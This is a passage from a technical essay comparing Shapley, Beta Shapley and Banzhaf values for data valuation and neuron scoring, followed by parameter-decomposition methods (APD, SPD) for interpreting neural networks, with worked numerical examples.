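About half of this sum comes from coalitions smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 units, coalitions of 1 to 99 units have 1% of the weight but contribute 53% of the score.

Under these assumptions the imbalance does little harm, because $c$ is the same at every size, so small and large coalitions rank the units alike. But the assumptions leave out what makes small training sets unrepresentative. They make utility depend only on proportions, so ten examples are as good as ten million with the same mix. The formula also has an error of order $1/n$, which includes what the smallest coalitions add beyond $c/k$. This error is only about $\log n$ times smaller than the main term, or about 9 times smaller for 10,000 units.

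### What the original experiments support

Ghorbani and Zou put wrong labels on part of three training sets and then inspected the examples from the lowest score upwards. They trained a simple spam filter on 3,000 messages, 600 of them mislabelled. They also trained a logistic regression on 1,000 flower images and a small convolutional network on 1,000 images of clothing, with 100 wrong labels in each set. In all three, Data Shapley found the wrong labels with the fewest inspections. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for the flowers but was about as good as random inspection for the other two.

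They also adapted a gender classifier to a more balanced population. Its training faces were 21% female and 5% black. All the images with negative scores were of men, and the most valuable fifth were of women. Deleting the negative images and giving more weight to valuable ones raised accuracy on the balanced test faces from 84.1% to 91.5%.

So the scores were useful here despite the small coalitions. But most of these models were simple classifiers, often on top of a pretrained network, and such models can learn something from ten examples. Ghorbani and Zou compared their estimates with exact Shapley values only for 4 to 14 training points. The correlations of 0.984 to 0.995 show that the sampling works, but with so few points every coalition is tiny, so the comparison can't show whether results from tiny coalitions predict results from large ones.

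The problem is worse for language models, because one trained from scratch on ten documents can't write a sentence. Suppose the utility is the fall in test loss. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 words has a loss of about 10.8. If training on all documents lowers this to 3, and training on a random 1% of them lowers it to 6, then $4.8/7.8$, or 62%, of all the credit comes from coalitions with less than 1% of the documents. Most of this credit is for teaching the model which words are common, which almost any document could do. If the utility is accuracy on difficult questions, small coalitions all score at chance, much like dead networks.

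This problem is smaller in fine-tuning, because even the empty coalition leaves a working model, the pretrained one. In-Run Data Shapley avoids it by applying each small coalition to the actual model for a single training step.

### Restricting the sizes

In *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation*, Watson, Kujawa and colleagues (2023) use only a limited range of coalition sizes. They argue that contributions to tiny coalitions are "largely noise" and that contributions to large ones are too small to matter. For strongly convex losses, adding an example to $k$ others changes the loss by at most a constant divided by $k$. The number of sampled coalitions needed for a given precision therefore falls as $1/k^2$, so small coalitions take little compute to train on but need many more samples.

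They tried coalition sizes from a third to two thirds of the data set, and from 20% to 30%. The rank correlation with ordinary Shapley estimates was between 0.84 and 0.98, and on a set of handwritten digits the computation took about a tenth of the time. For a pretrained network, coalitions of around 20 examples gave a correlation of 0.84. The agreement suggests that tiny coalitions had little effect on the ranking in these tasks, but it can't show which ranking is better where the two differ.

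Scores averaged over only the middle third of coalition sizes do not generally satisfy efficiency. By the same argument as for $u(k)$ above, they sum to about $3\,[u(2n/3) - u(n/3)]$. If average accuracy is 0.90 at a third of the data and 0.92 at two thirds, the scores sum to about 0.06, whatever the final model's accuracy.

Distributional Shapley looks like another remedy but leaves the sizes alone. Ghorbani and colleagues wanted a seller's price for a data point to make sense to a buyer with different data, so they average the point's Shapley value over random data sets of size $m$. They prove that this equals

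$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[v(S \cup \{z\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $S$ contains $k$ random examples and $k$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $m-1$. The score no longer depends on which other examples a particular seller owns, and similar points get similar values if the learning algorithm is stable. But sets of three examples still count as much as sets of $m-3$.

### Choosing larger units

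Small coalitions are less of a problem when each unit is large. Ghorbani and Zou also scored the 22 health centres that supplied patient records to UK Biobank, a medical database, treating each centre as a single unit. The skin cancer prediction task had 12,838 records, so even a coalition of one centre had about 580 on average, enough to train a simple model.

Scoring whole centres also revealed a problem that scoring single records might have hidden. Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. In the whole population, older people were more likely to have a diagnosis, but in Nottingham's records the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly, which may be why the data worsened the model's predictions. The drawback of scoring larger units is that good and bad records share one score.

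### Using only coalitions that occur

A mixture-of-experts model never runs all its parts at once. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) scores experts using only the combinations that the router chose on 25 sample inputs for a task, so every coalition in the average is one the model uses.

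This avoids broken networks but leaves little of the Shapley value. If the router always picks eight experts, there is no record of what seven would do. Zhang estimates the utility of seven experts by counting the recorded combinations that contain them and multiplying by a scaling factor that depends on which expert was removed. The same seven experts can therefore have two different utilities. The Shapley axioms assume a single utility function, so they don't apply here. Utility also measures only how often the router chose a combination, not how well the model performed.

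The scores still worked for pruning. Using them to remove 40% of the experts from the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B left an average accuracy of 81.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 82.9% for the full model and 57.3% after removing the least-used experts. The best rival method, EASY-EP, reached 79.1%. But over 90% of the lead over EASY-EP came from one set of science questions, on which the pruned model beat the full one by nine points. On the other six benchmarks, the lead averaged 0.2 points.

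For attention heads, one can also avoid broken networks by computing a coalition's utility from heads recorded in the intact model. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) records the word each head attends to most and uses the joint entropy of these words, a measure of how much they vary together, as the utility. The resulting score counts only single heads and pairs.

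However, the score has a sign error. By the paper's general formula, the term for a pair of heads should subtract the information they share, but the score adds it. If two heads always make the same choice, and that choice has an entropy of 1 bit, each head's Shapley value is 0.5, but the score gives each 1.5. The score therefore overvalues redundant heads, which are the natural ones to prune. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 when the heads were chosen at random. When up to about 12% of heads were removed, random choice sometimes worked better.

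### What small coalitions reveal

If only nearly complete coalitions counted, the Shapley value would become the leave-one-out effect, which misses any contribution that another unit can replace. Small training sets probably helped in the mislabelling experiments, because one wrong label does visible damage among twenty examples but almost none among a thousand.

The early death of Inception-v3 limits this advantage for neurons. Suppose removing filter P lowers accuracy by $a$ whenever the network still works, while filters Q and R back each other up, so that accuracy falls by $a$ only when both are gone. If a fraction $x$ of the filters is missing, R is missing with probability $x$. When the network dies at $x = 0.1$, the scores are

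$$\phi_P = \int_0^{0.1} a\,dx = 0.1a, \qquad \phi_Q = \int_0^{0.1} a\,x\,dx = 0.005a.$$

P scores 20 times as much as Q. If the network still worked no matter how many filters were missing, P would score $a$ and Q would score $a/2$, a ratio of only 2. So Neuron Shapley treats backups more like leave-one-out does than its formula suggests.

Training with dropout makes partial networks work better. Ghorbani and Zou retrained SqueezeNet with dropout, and it then tolerated the removal of almost half of its filters, lowest-scoring first. But its accuracy was 95% instead of 98%, and the scores describe the retrained network, not the original one.

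One can instead look for redundancy in an existing network by choosing a small group of units, leaving the rest of the network intact, and averaging over subsets of that group. The six neurons that make a language model choose a vowel after "an" suit this method because the model still does so when any one of them is removed, but not when all six are. Shapley values for these neurons would divide their joint effect among them, but would not sum to the model's whole output. Someone also has to find the group first.

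## Deciding whether to drop efficiency

The Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight because of the efficiency axiom, so anyone who wants different weights must drop it. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, argue that dropping it does little harm in machine learning. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant changes the sum of the scores but not their order, and people who search for mislabelled examples need only the order.

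### Rescaling and reweighting

The argument is correct about rescaling, but dropping efficiency also allows other changes. Suppose a data set has three examples. The utility is 0.3 for P alone and 0.2 for Q or R alone. It is 0.4 for P and Q, 0.3 for P and R, 0.5 for Q and R, and 0.5 for all three. The table shows the average marginal contributions of P and Q by the number of other examples present, followed by three ways to combine them:

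| | No others | One other | Both others | Shapley | Shapley doubled | Weights 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Doubling the scores leaves Q ahead, but giving small coalitions most of the weight puts P ahead. The three examples' reweighted scores sum to 0.62. Dividing them by 1.24 would restore the total of 0.5 but not the original order.

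Reweighting would be harmless if all examples' contributions shrank at a common rate as coalitions grew, as they approximately do in the asymptotic analysis by Tamine and colleagues. But here, P's contribution falls to zero while Q's stays the same.

Semivalues are the scoring rules that satisfy linearity, symmetry and a stronger form of the dummy axiom: an example that adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition must get a score of $c$. Let $\Delta_k(i)$ be example $i$'s average marginal contribution to coalitions of $k$ other examples. Kwon and Zou state a theorem from 1981 that a rule is a semivalue exactly when it has the form

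$$\phi_i = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} p_k\,\Delta_k(i), \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} p_k = 1,$$

with the same weights $p_k$ for every example and every utility function. The Shapley value sets every $p_k$ to $1/n$, and leave-one-out puts all the weight on $k = n-1$. Doubled Shapley values are not a semivalue, because an example that always adds $c$ would get $2c$.

Kwon and Zou also prove that two semivalues are identical if their scores have the same sum for every utility function. To see why, let $v(S) = 1$ if $S$ has more than $k$ members, and 0 otherwise. An example changes the utility only when it joins exactly $k$ others, so every score is $p_k$ and the scores sum to $n p_k$. The sums for all $k$ therefore determine all the weights. Efficiency requires each sum to be 1, so $p_k = 1/n$ for every $k$.

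Dropping efficiency affects more than the scale, because it leaves a designer with $n - 1$ free weights to choose, and the choice can change the ranking.

### Beta Shapley and small coalitions

Beta Shapley reduces the choice to two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$p_k = \binom{n-1}{k}\int_0^1 t^{k}(1-t)^{n-1-k} f(t)\,dt, \qquad f(t) \propto t^{\beta-1}(1-t)^{\alpha-1}.$$

One can read this as a recipe for drawing a coalition. Draw a probability $t$ from the density $f$, then include each of the other examples independently with probability $t$. For a data set of 200 examples, this gives:

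| Score | Average $t$ | Average number of the 199 others |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 1/17 | 12 |
| Beta(4,1) | 1/5 | 40 |
| Beta(1,1), the Shapley value | 1/2 | 99.5 |
| Beta(1,16) | 16/17 | 187 |

Kwon and Zou favour small coalitions because an example's effect is easier to detect there. In simulations with 500 examples, they compared the average size of a marginal contribution with its standard deviation over random draws of the other data. This signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as coalitions grew. They also flipped 10% of the labels in data sets of 200 examples. Mislabelled examples contributed clearly less than clean ones in small coalitions, but the two groups were hard to tell apart in coalitions of more than about 150 examples.

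Their theorem only partly supports the case for small coalitions, which depends mainly on experiments. According to the theorem, the variance of the average contribution is about $j^2\zeta_1/n$ for coalitions of size $j$, where $\zeta_1$ measures how much one other example affects the contribution. But $\zeta_1$ also depends on $j$ and can shrink as $j$ grows, so the formula alone doesn't show that the noise increases with $j$. The theorem also covers only sizes well below $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 22 for 500 examples.

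The main experiments used logistic regression on 15 classification data sets. One task was to find flipped labels, measured by F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are truly mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples found. Another was to train on a quarter of the data, choosing high-scoring examples more often. The averages were:

| Score | F1 for flipped labels | Accuracy with a quarter of the data |
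|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random choice | | 0.722 |

Using even smaller coalitions, of just one other example, lowered the F1 to 0.442, which Kwon and Zou attribute to models that fail to train on so little data. In a third task, they deleted the lowest-scoring examples step by step, and Data Shapley did slightly better than the other methods. They explain that deletion starts from the full data set, so contributions to large coalitions matter more. The best weights therefore depend on the task, and how to find them remains an open question.

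### The Banzhaf value and its safety margin

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, address a different kind of noise. The noise in the Beta Shapley simulations comes from which other examples happen to be in the data. Neural networks add another source, because two training runs on the same subset can reach different accuracies. To make rankings robust to this, Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight:

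$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This amounts to fixing $t$ at one half, so a coin toss decides whether each other example is in the coalition. Because there are far more medium-sized subsets than small or large ones, with 199 other examples nearly all the weight is on coalitions of 80 to 120 examples.

The argument for equal weights uses a *safety margin*. Two examples $i$ and $j$ are $\tau$-distinguishable if, at every coalition size, replacing $j$ with $i$ raises average utility by at least $\tau$. A perturbation changes the utilities of the $2^n$ subsets, and its size is the length of the vector of these changes. The safety margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that can reverse the order of some $\tau$-distinguishable pair.

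Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue. As multiples of the leave-one-out margin, the margins are

$$\text{Shapley: } \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{k}^{-1}}}, \qquad \text{Banzhaf: } 2^{n/2-1}.$$

For 20 examples, these are about 13 and 512. The most damaging perturbation changes the utilities with the largest weights, which for the Shapley value are those of single examples and of data sets with one example missing. Equal weights avoid this weakness because no utility counts more than another.

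The theorem allows any pattern of errors, even one designed by an adversary. Wang and Jia defend this worst-case assumption by arguing that the real distribution of training noise is hard to derive even for one-dimensional linear regression, and that nobody can measure it for exponentially many subsets. They also list the assumption as a limitation, since ordinary training noise is not adversarial.

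The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially with the number of examples $n$, but an error of $\varepsilon$ in every utility is a perturbation of size $\varepsilon\,2^{n/2}$, which grows at the same rate. The guarantee therefore tolerates errors of up to a fixed fraction of $\tau$ in each utility, however many examples there are.

I think the condition on $\tau$ is the bigger restriction. The gap between two examples must be at least $\tau$ at every coalition size, but in the Beta Shapley experiments the gap between clean and mislabelled examples nearly vanished in large coalitions. For such pairs $\tau$ is close to zero, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. If the difference is mainly in small coalitions, weights that favour them may separate the pair more reliably.

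In practice the Banzhaf ranking was much more stable. Wang and Jia scored 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in training randomness. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Banzhaf values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out.

They then trained neural networks on 13 data sets, using the scores to set how often training drew each example. Banzhaf values gave the best or joint best accuracy on 11 of them. The average gain was small, with accuracy at 77.8% for Banzhaf values, 76.9% for Shapley values and 76.1% for uniform sampling. Banzhaf values were best at finding flipped labels on only six data sets, so a stable ranking was not always better at finding errors. Wang and Jia say Banzhaf values performed best overall, but the average F1 in their results is higher for Data Shapley, at 0.348 against 0.329.

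The Banzhaf value also takes less compute to estimate. One can train models on random subsets, then estimate an example's score as the average utility of the subsets with it minus the average utility of those without it. Every trained model helps to estimate every example's score. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue can be written as a difference of two plain averages in this way.

### Rankings that change with the utility

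Once the weights are fixed, the ranking still depends on how one measures performance. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, scored 100 training examples from each of eight data sets, once with accuracy as the utility and once with F1. The table shows the Kendall correlation between the two rankings for five of them, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

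| Data set | Shapley | Beta(4,1) | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | −0.44 | 0.87 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

On the Credit data, examples whose Shapley values rank high under accuracy tend to rank low under F1. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of test cases that are actually positive, $\gamma$ the fraction that the model classifies as positive, and $\lambda$ the fraction that are true positives. Then accuracy is $1 - \pi + 2\lambda - \gamma$ and F1 is $2\lambda/(\pi + \gamma)$. Suppose $\pi = 0.4$, and adding an example raises $\lambda$ from 0.20 to 0.22 and $\gamma$ from 0.30 to 0.35. The example then lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.69 but raises F1 from 0.571 to 0.587.

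To explain the pattern, Tamine, Vono and colleagues give each example two scores, one with $\lambda$ as the utility and one with $\gamma$. They approximate each metric by a weighted sum of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, so an example's score for that metric is the same weighted sum of its two scores. If the two scores are nearly proportional across examples, changing the metric either barely affects the ranking or reverses it. On Titanic, the effects on $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ were most closely aligned in medium-sized coalitions, where most of the Banzhaf value's weight falls. Pol shows that the Banzhaf value is not guaranteed to have this advantage.

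Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, study choices that are easier to overlook. For instance, ordinary least squares with 100 input variables has no unique solution on a subset of fewer than 100 examples. An analyst could reasonably either add regularisation for these subsets or treat them as worthless. One popular software package ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default.

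They computed Shapley values under different cut-offs, up to a tenth of the data, and treated coalitions smaller than the cut-off as untrained. On a credit data set, the median example's payout differed between its best and worst cut-offs by about five times the average payout. The cut-off hardly changed Banzhaf rankings, because small coalitions have so little weight in them. But Banzhaf rankings were about as sensitive as Shapley rankings to changing the cost of a false positive or replacing mean squared error with its square root.

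Taking the square root of the squared error doesn't change which of two models is better, but it changes the size of an improvement. If P lowers the squared error from 100 to 81 and Q lowers it from 9 to 1, P gets more credit, 19 against 8. After taking square roots, P gets 1 and Q gets 2. Leave-one-out rankings don't change, because all the comparisons start from the same full model.

Many practical decisions stay largely the same under these changes. When Diehl and Wilson varied one choice at a time and deleted the lowest-scoring tenth of the data, the outcome changed for only 2% to 5% of examples. Payments are easier to manipulate, since a dishonest analyst could try several defensible utilities and report the one that favours particular owners. Diehl and Wilson prove that this search needs little extra computation for several families of utilities.

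An honest analyst can use the same shortcut as a check. If they store each example's average marginal contribution at every coalition size, they can calculate any semivalue without retraining. If they also store the models' predictions, they can change the metric too.

### Copies and false data

Banzhaf values also treat duplicates differently from Shapley values. In the duplicate game, where one copy is enough for a utility of 1, each of $m$ copies has a Shapley value of $1/m$. Its Banzhaf value is $1/2^{m-1}$, because it adds utility to only one of the $2^{m-1}$ subsets of the other copies, the empty one.

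Suppose an owner and a rival hold one copy each, and the owner secretly makes more:

| Owner's copies | Owner, Shapley | Owner, Banzhaf | Rival, Banzhaf | Owner's share of Banzhaf sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 |

A second copy raises the owner's Shapley total from 1/2 to 2/3 but leaves the Banzhaf total at 1/2. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that replicating data never lowers an owner's Shapley total if copies are redundant and marginal contributions never grow as coalitions grow.

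In any game where copies are redundant, adding a second copy of a player leaves each copy with half of the original Banzhaf score. Each copy contributes only when the other is absent, which is true of half of all subsets.

But the last column shows that this protection disappears if payments are proportional to Banzhaf values. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on nearest-neighbour classifiers, mention normalising the values so that they add up to the total. In this game normalising restores the Shapley shares, because any rule that divides a fixed total equally among three copies gives two thirds to whoever holds two. Scoring each owner as a single unit avoids the problem, provided that an owner can't register under two names.

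Adding useless data can also reduce the credit that useful data receives. Zhang and colleagues added randomly labelled points to a small data set for a five-nearest-neighbour classifier. The original points' total Shapley value fell by more than 25%, while their Banzhaf values did not change. A distant point can affect a prediction only if fewer than five nearer points are in the coalition. That is common in small coalitions but rare when each point is present with probability one half, as in the Banzhaf value.

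### Payments and the size of a score

Dropping efficiency changes what the scores add up to. Let the learning curve $u(t)$ be the average utility when each example is included independently with probability $t$. Increasing $t$ adds examples at random, so the slope $u'(t)$ is the sum of the examples' average marginal contributions at that $t$. Shapley values sum to the average of this slope over $t$ from 0 to 1, which is $u(1) - u(0)$. Banzhaf values sum to $u'(\tfrac12)$, the slope when half the data is included on average.

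Suppose accuracy is 0.50 without data and 0.92 with all of it, and average accuracy rises from 0.89 to 0.90 as the probability $t$ of including each example goes from 0.45 to 0.55. The Shapley values sum to 0.42, but the Banzhaf values sum to only about 0.1. A Banzhaf value still measures the average effect of adding an example to a random half of the data, but it isn't a share of the final model's accuracy gain.

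Normalising Banzhaf values turns them into shares of the total but breaks linearity. Suppose one buyer's model is worth 1 if it has data from at least one of the owners A, B and C, and another buyer's is worth 1 if it has A's data. If the buyers pay separately by normalised Banzhaf value, A receives $1/3 + 1 = 1.33$. If they pool their payments, the Banzhaf values are 5/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and A receives $2 \times 5/7 = 1.43$. The Shapley value gives A 1.33 either way.

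A fixed total is most useful when there are few sellers and a natural starting point. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) divides credit among sources of preference data, meaning records of which of two answers people or models preferred. The empty coalition is the language model before this training, so efficiency divides the whole improvement among the sources. The method avoids training a model for every coalition by combining the probabilities from models trained on one source each. This is exact only if training reaches its optimum. The sources' shares still varied with the reward model used to judge the answers. Efficiency makes the shares add up to the total, but it doesn't ensure that the total measures what the buyer values.

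The size of a Shapley value also depends on how many others share the total. By the $(\log n)/n$ approximation of Tamine and colleagues, a data set's score becomes about 50 times smaller when the number of owners grows from 100 to 10,000, even if the data set stays the same. A price per unit of score would have to change with the number of owners, while a percentage of the total would not.

### Banzhaf values for neurons

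Switching to Banzhaf values would worsen the problem of dead networks. For the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, coalition size would average 8,608, with a standard deviation of 66. Almost every network in the average would therefore be dead, whereas the Shapley value puts a tenth of its weight on working ones.

The safety margin doesn't help here either. If no filter makes a difference in dead networks, no pair of filters has a positive gap $\tau$ at every size. The noise is also different, because ablation uses one trained network without retraining it. Testing each ablated network on more images reduces this noise.

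Dropping efficiency could still help if the weights favour large coalitions. Under Beta(1,16), the chance that fewer than 10% of the filters are missing is about $1 - 0.9^{16} = 0.81$, compared with 0.10 for the Shapley value. So the weights that best suit a fragile network are the ones whose scores did worst at finding mislabelled data. They also give redundant filters even less credit relative to filters that always matter. In the earlier example, where filter P always matters and filter Q has a backup, P's score was 20 times Q's under the Shapley value and would be about 27 times Q's under Beta(1,16).

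Banzhaf values are more reasonable for a small group of neurons in an otherwise intact network, since half of the group may be enough for the behaviour. But if any one of six neurons is sufficient, each gets a Banzhaf value of 1/32 instead of the Shapley value of 1/6. Low scores for redundant units discourage data sellers from making copies, but neurons aren't duplicated to earn higher scores. The low scores would only hide the group from someone who wants to know which neurons can produce the behaviour.

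## Splitting a network's weights into parts that meet stated criteria

Every score so far applies to a unit chosen in advance, such as a neuron, an attention head or a small group of neurons. In parameter decomposition, researchers instead specify the criteria a good unit should meet, then train a set of units until they meet them. Each unit is a portion of the network's weights, so it can include parts of many neurons in several layers.

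Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). They start from the idea that a network doesn't need all of its machinery for every input. If part of the weights stores the fact that the sky is blue, it should be possible to remove that part on an unrelated input without changing the output. They call such a part a *parameter component* and set three criteria:

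- *Faithfulness*: the components sum to the network's weights.
- *Minimality*: as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- *Simplicity*: each component covers few layers, and its weight matrices have low rank, meaning that they read from few independent directions.

Without simplicity the task would be trivial, because the whole network, treated as a single component, is perfectly faithful and minimal.

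### How APD finds the components

Let $\theta^*$ be the list of all the network's weights. Each component $P_c$ is a list of the same length, so it contains a full set of weight matrices, most of which should end up close to zero. Training repeats five steps for each batch of inputs:

1. Run the original network and compute the gradient of each output with respect to every weight.
2. Give each component a score:
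$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_j \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\,P_{c,j}\Big)^2}.$$
The inner sum estimates how much output $o$ would change if $P_c$ disappeared. Squaring and averaging over the $d$ outputs gives one number without a sign.
3. Select the components with the highest scores. The designer sets $k$, the average number per input, and a single input can use more or fewer.
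4. Run the network a second time with only the selected components, using the weights $\kappa(x) = \sum_c s_c(x)P_c$, where $s_c(x)$ is 1 for a selected component and 0 otherwise.
5. Adjust all the components to lower the loss
$$\Big\lVert\theta^* - \sum_c P_c\Big\rVert^2 + \beta\,D\big(f(x|\theta^*),\, f(x|\kappa(x))\big) + \alpha\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p .$$

The three terms correspond to faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. $D$ is the distance between the outputs of the two runs. The $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$'s matrix in layer $l$. When $p$ is between 0 and 1, the last term approximates the matrix's rank.

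The constant $\alpha$ controls how finely the method divides the weights. In the idealised version of the loss, $\alpha = 0$ merges all the components back into the original network, while a very large $\alpha$ leaves only rank-one components. The criteria therefore determine the components only after someone chooses how to trade one criterion against another.

### Weights that sum and effects that don't

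Faithfulness resembles completeness, but it requires the components to sum to the original weights, and a nonlinearity can prevent their effects on the output from summing in the same way. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - 2x_2)$, and we split its weights $(3, -2)$ into the components $(3, 0)$ and $(0, -2)$. For the input $(1, 1)$, the neuron outputs 1, but the components used separately output 3 and 0, which sum to 3.

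| | Component $(3, 0)$ | Component $(0, -2)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with this component alone | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fall in output if we remove it | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Gradient × component | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| APD score | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The decomposition is perfectly faithful, yet neither the components' separate outputs nor the effects of removing them sum to 1. The gradient-times-component scores do sum to 1, but only because this output is proportional to the weights. In a bias-free network with two such layers, the same scores would sum to twice the output, because each layer's scores sum to the whole output. The APD scores also lose their signs, but this doesn't matter because APD uses them only to select components. Anyone who wants shares of the output has to compute them separately, for example as Shapley values over the finished components.

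Faithfulness also conflicts with implementation invariance. Two networks with different weights need different components, even if they compute the same function. Braun and colleagues intend this, because they want to describe each network's own computation, not just its behaviour. They are less satisfied that the measure of simplicity depends on how a computation is divided among layers. If one network does a computation in a single layer and another spreads it over two, the second can have a higher total rank and be rated more complex. The loss used in practice also depends on scale, because rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the singular values used in place of rank, even though it leaves every rank unchanged.

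### Minimality and redundant components

The classical axioms determine how to divide credit but not how few units should receive any, so minimality has no counterpart among them. The closest is the dummy axiom. Let $K$ be the set of components that count as active on some input, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the components in $S$ are present. Braun and colleagues' strict definition of inactivity requires the output to survive the removal of inactive components in any combination:

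$$v(S) = v(N) \quad \text{for every } S \supseteq K.$$

The network's output must also stay the same under partial removal of the inactive components. Every inactive component is thus a dummy in a game where the members of $K$ are always present, though it may not be one in the full game.

Minimality can conflict with symmetry. Suppose components A and B each add 1 to a quantity that later layers cap at 1. Either is enough, so $K = \{A\}$, $K = \{B\}$ and $K = \{A, B\}$ all meet the condition. Symmetry requires treating A and B alike, and the Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each. Minimality rules out the set with both and leaves an arbitrary choice between the other two. If A is always chosen, B looks inactive on every input, even though it is a working backup.

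Under the strict definition, $K$ can leave out a backup component but must include components that cancel each other. If A adds 1 to the output and B subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so $K$ must contain both.

### Errors that change the units

Checking every combination of inactive components would take far too many runs, so APD relies on the gradient scores from step 2. These scores fail under saturation, because a component scores zero wherever the output is flat, even if the network needs it. In the capped example, A and B both score zero, so the selection can omit both.

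In ordinary attribution, such an error gives a unit the wrong score but doesn't change the unit. In APD, it changes the units themselves, because the second run leaves out a component that the network needs, and training then adjusts the selected components to make up for it. Braun and colleagues expect this problem when the softmax in an attention head saturates, and suggest integrated gradients or learned masks as alternatives.

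Testing only one selection of components per input leaves another loophole. The components could be small expert networks unrelated to the original, each able to perform one of its tasks, plus a last component equal to $\theta^*$ minus the sum of the experts. These components sum to the original weights, and one expert is enough for each input, but we would learn nothing from them about how the original works. Testing partial removal would detect this, because an expert combined with half of the last component would usually give a wrong output.

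### What APD recovered

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network compresses 5 features into 2 dimensions and reconstructs them, and a larger version compresses 40 into 10. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so a correct decomposition has one component per column. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could find at most 2 parts in the smaller network and 10 in the larger. APD found a component for every column. The components closely matched the columns in direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 in the smaller network and 0.996 in the larger, but had only 89% and 94% of the correct length.

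A harder network computes $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each neuron has to take part in several computations. APD learned a component for each input. Removing half of the components badly damaged the output if those for the active inputs were among them, but otherwise barely affected it. Some components also did part of a second input's computation. Results were similar but less clean when the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

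The choice of $k$ caused much of the trouble. On average one input was active at a time, but some examples had several, so with $k = 1$ more components merged two computations. With $k = 1.28$ fewer components did so, but APD split some computations among several components. In the two-layer network, restricting each layer's part of a component to rank one largely solved both problems.

### Learned importance and random ablation

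*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a method, SPD, that writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one *subcomponents* $U_cV_c^\top$, each the product of a column and a row. A subcomponent takes far less memory than a full copy of the network's weights, and a matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns.

SPD replaces both the gradient score and the selection of the top $k$. Small auxiliary networks predict each subcomponent's *causal importance* $g_c(x)$, a number from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

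$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays intact, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. Training requires the masked network to match the original's output and penalises $\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$, so the auxiliary networks learn to predict low importance wherever ablation is harmless. This tests the effect of removal directly instead of estimating it from a gradient. Because the ablation shrinks weights, it doesn't require a replacement activation, but zero weights are still a baseline.

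The exponent $p$ affects how importance is split between the redundant parts A and B. If the output must be preserved under every permitted mask, their importances must sum to at least 1. Importances of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1, while one half each gives $2^{1-p}$. The equal split therefore has the higher penalty when $p = 0.5$ (1.41) and the lower penalty when $p = 2$ (0.5). So whether interchangeable parts get equal importance can depend on $p$, which designers choose for training reasons.

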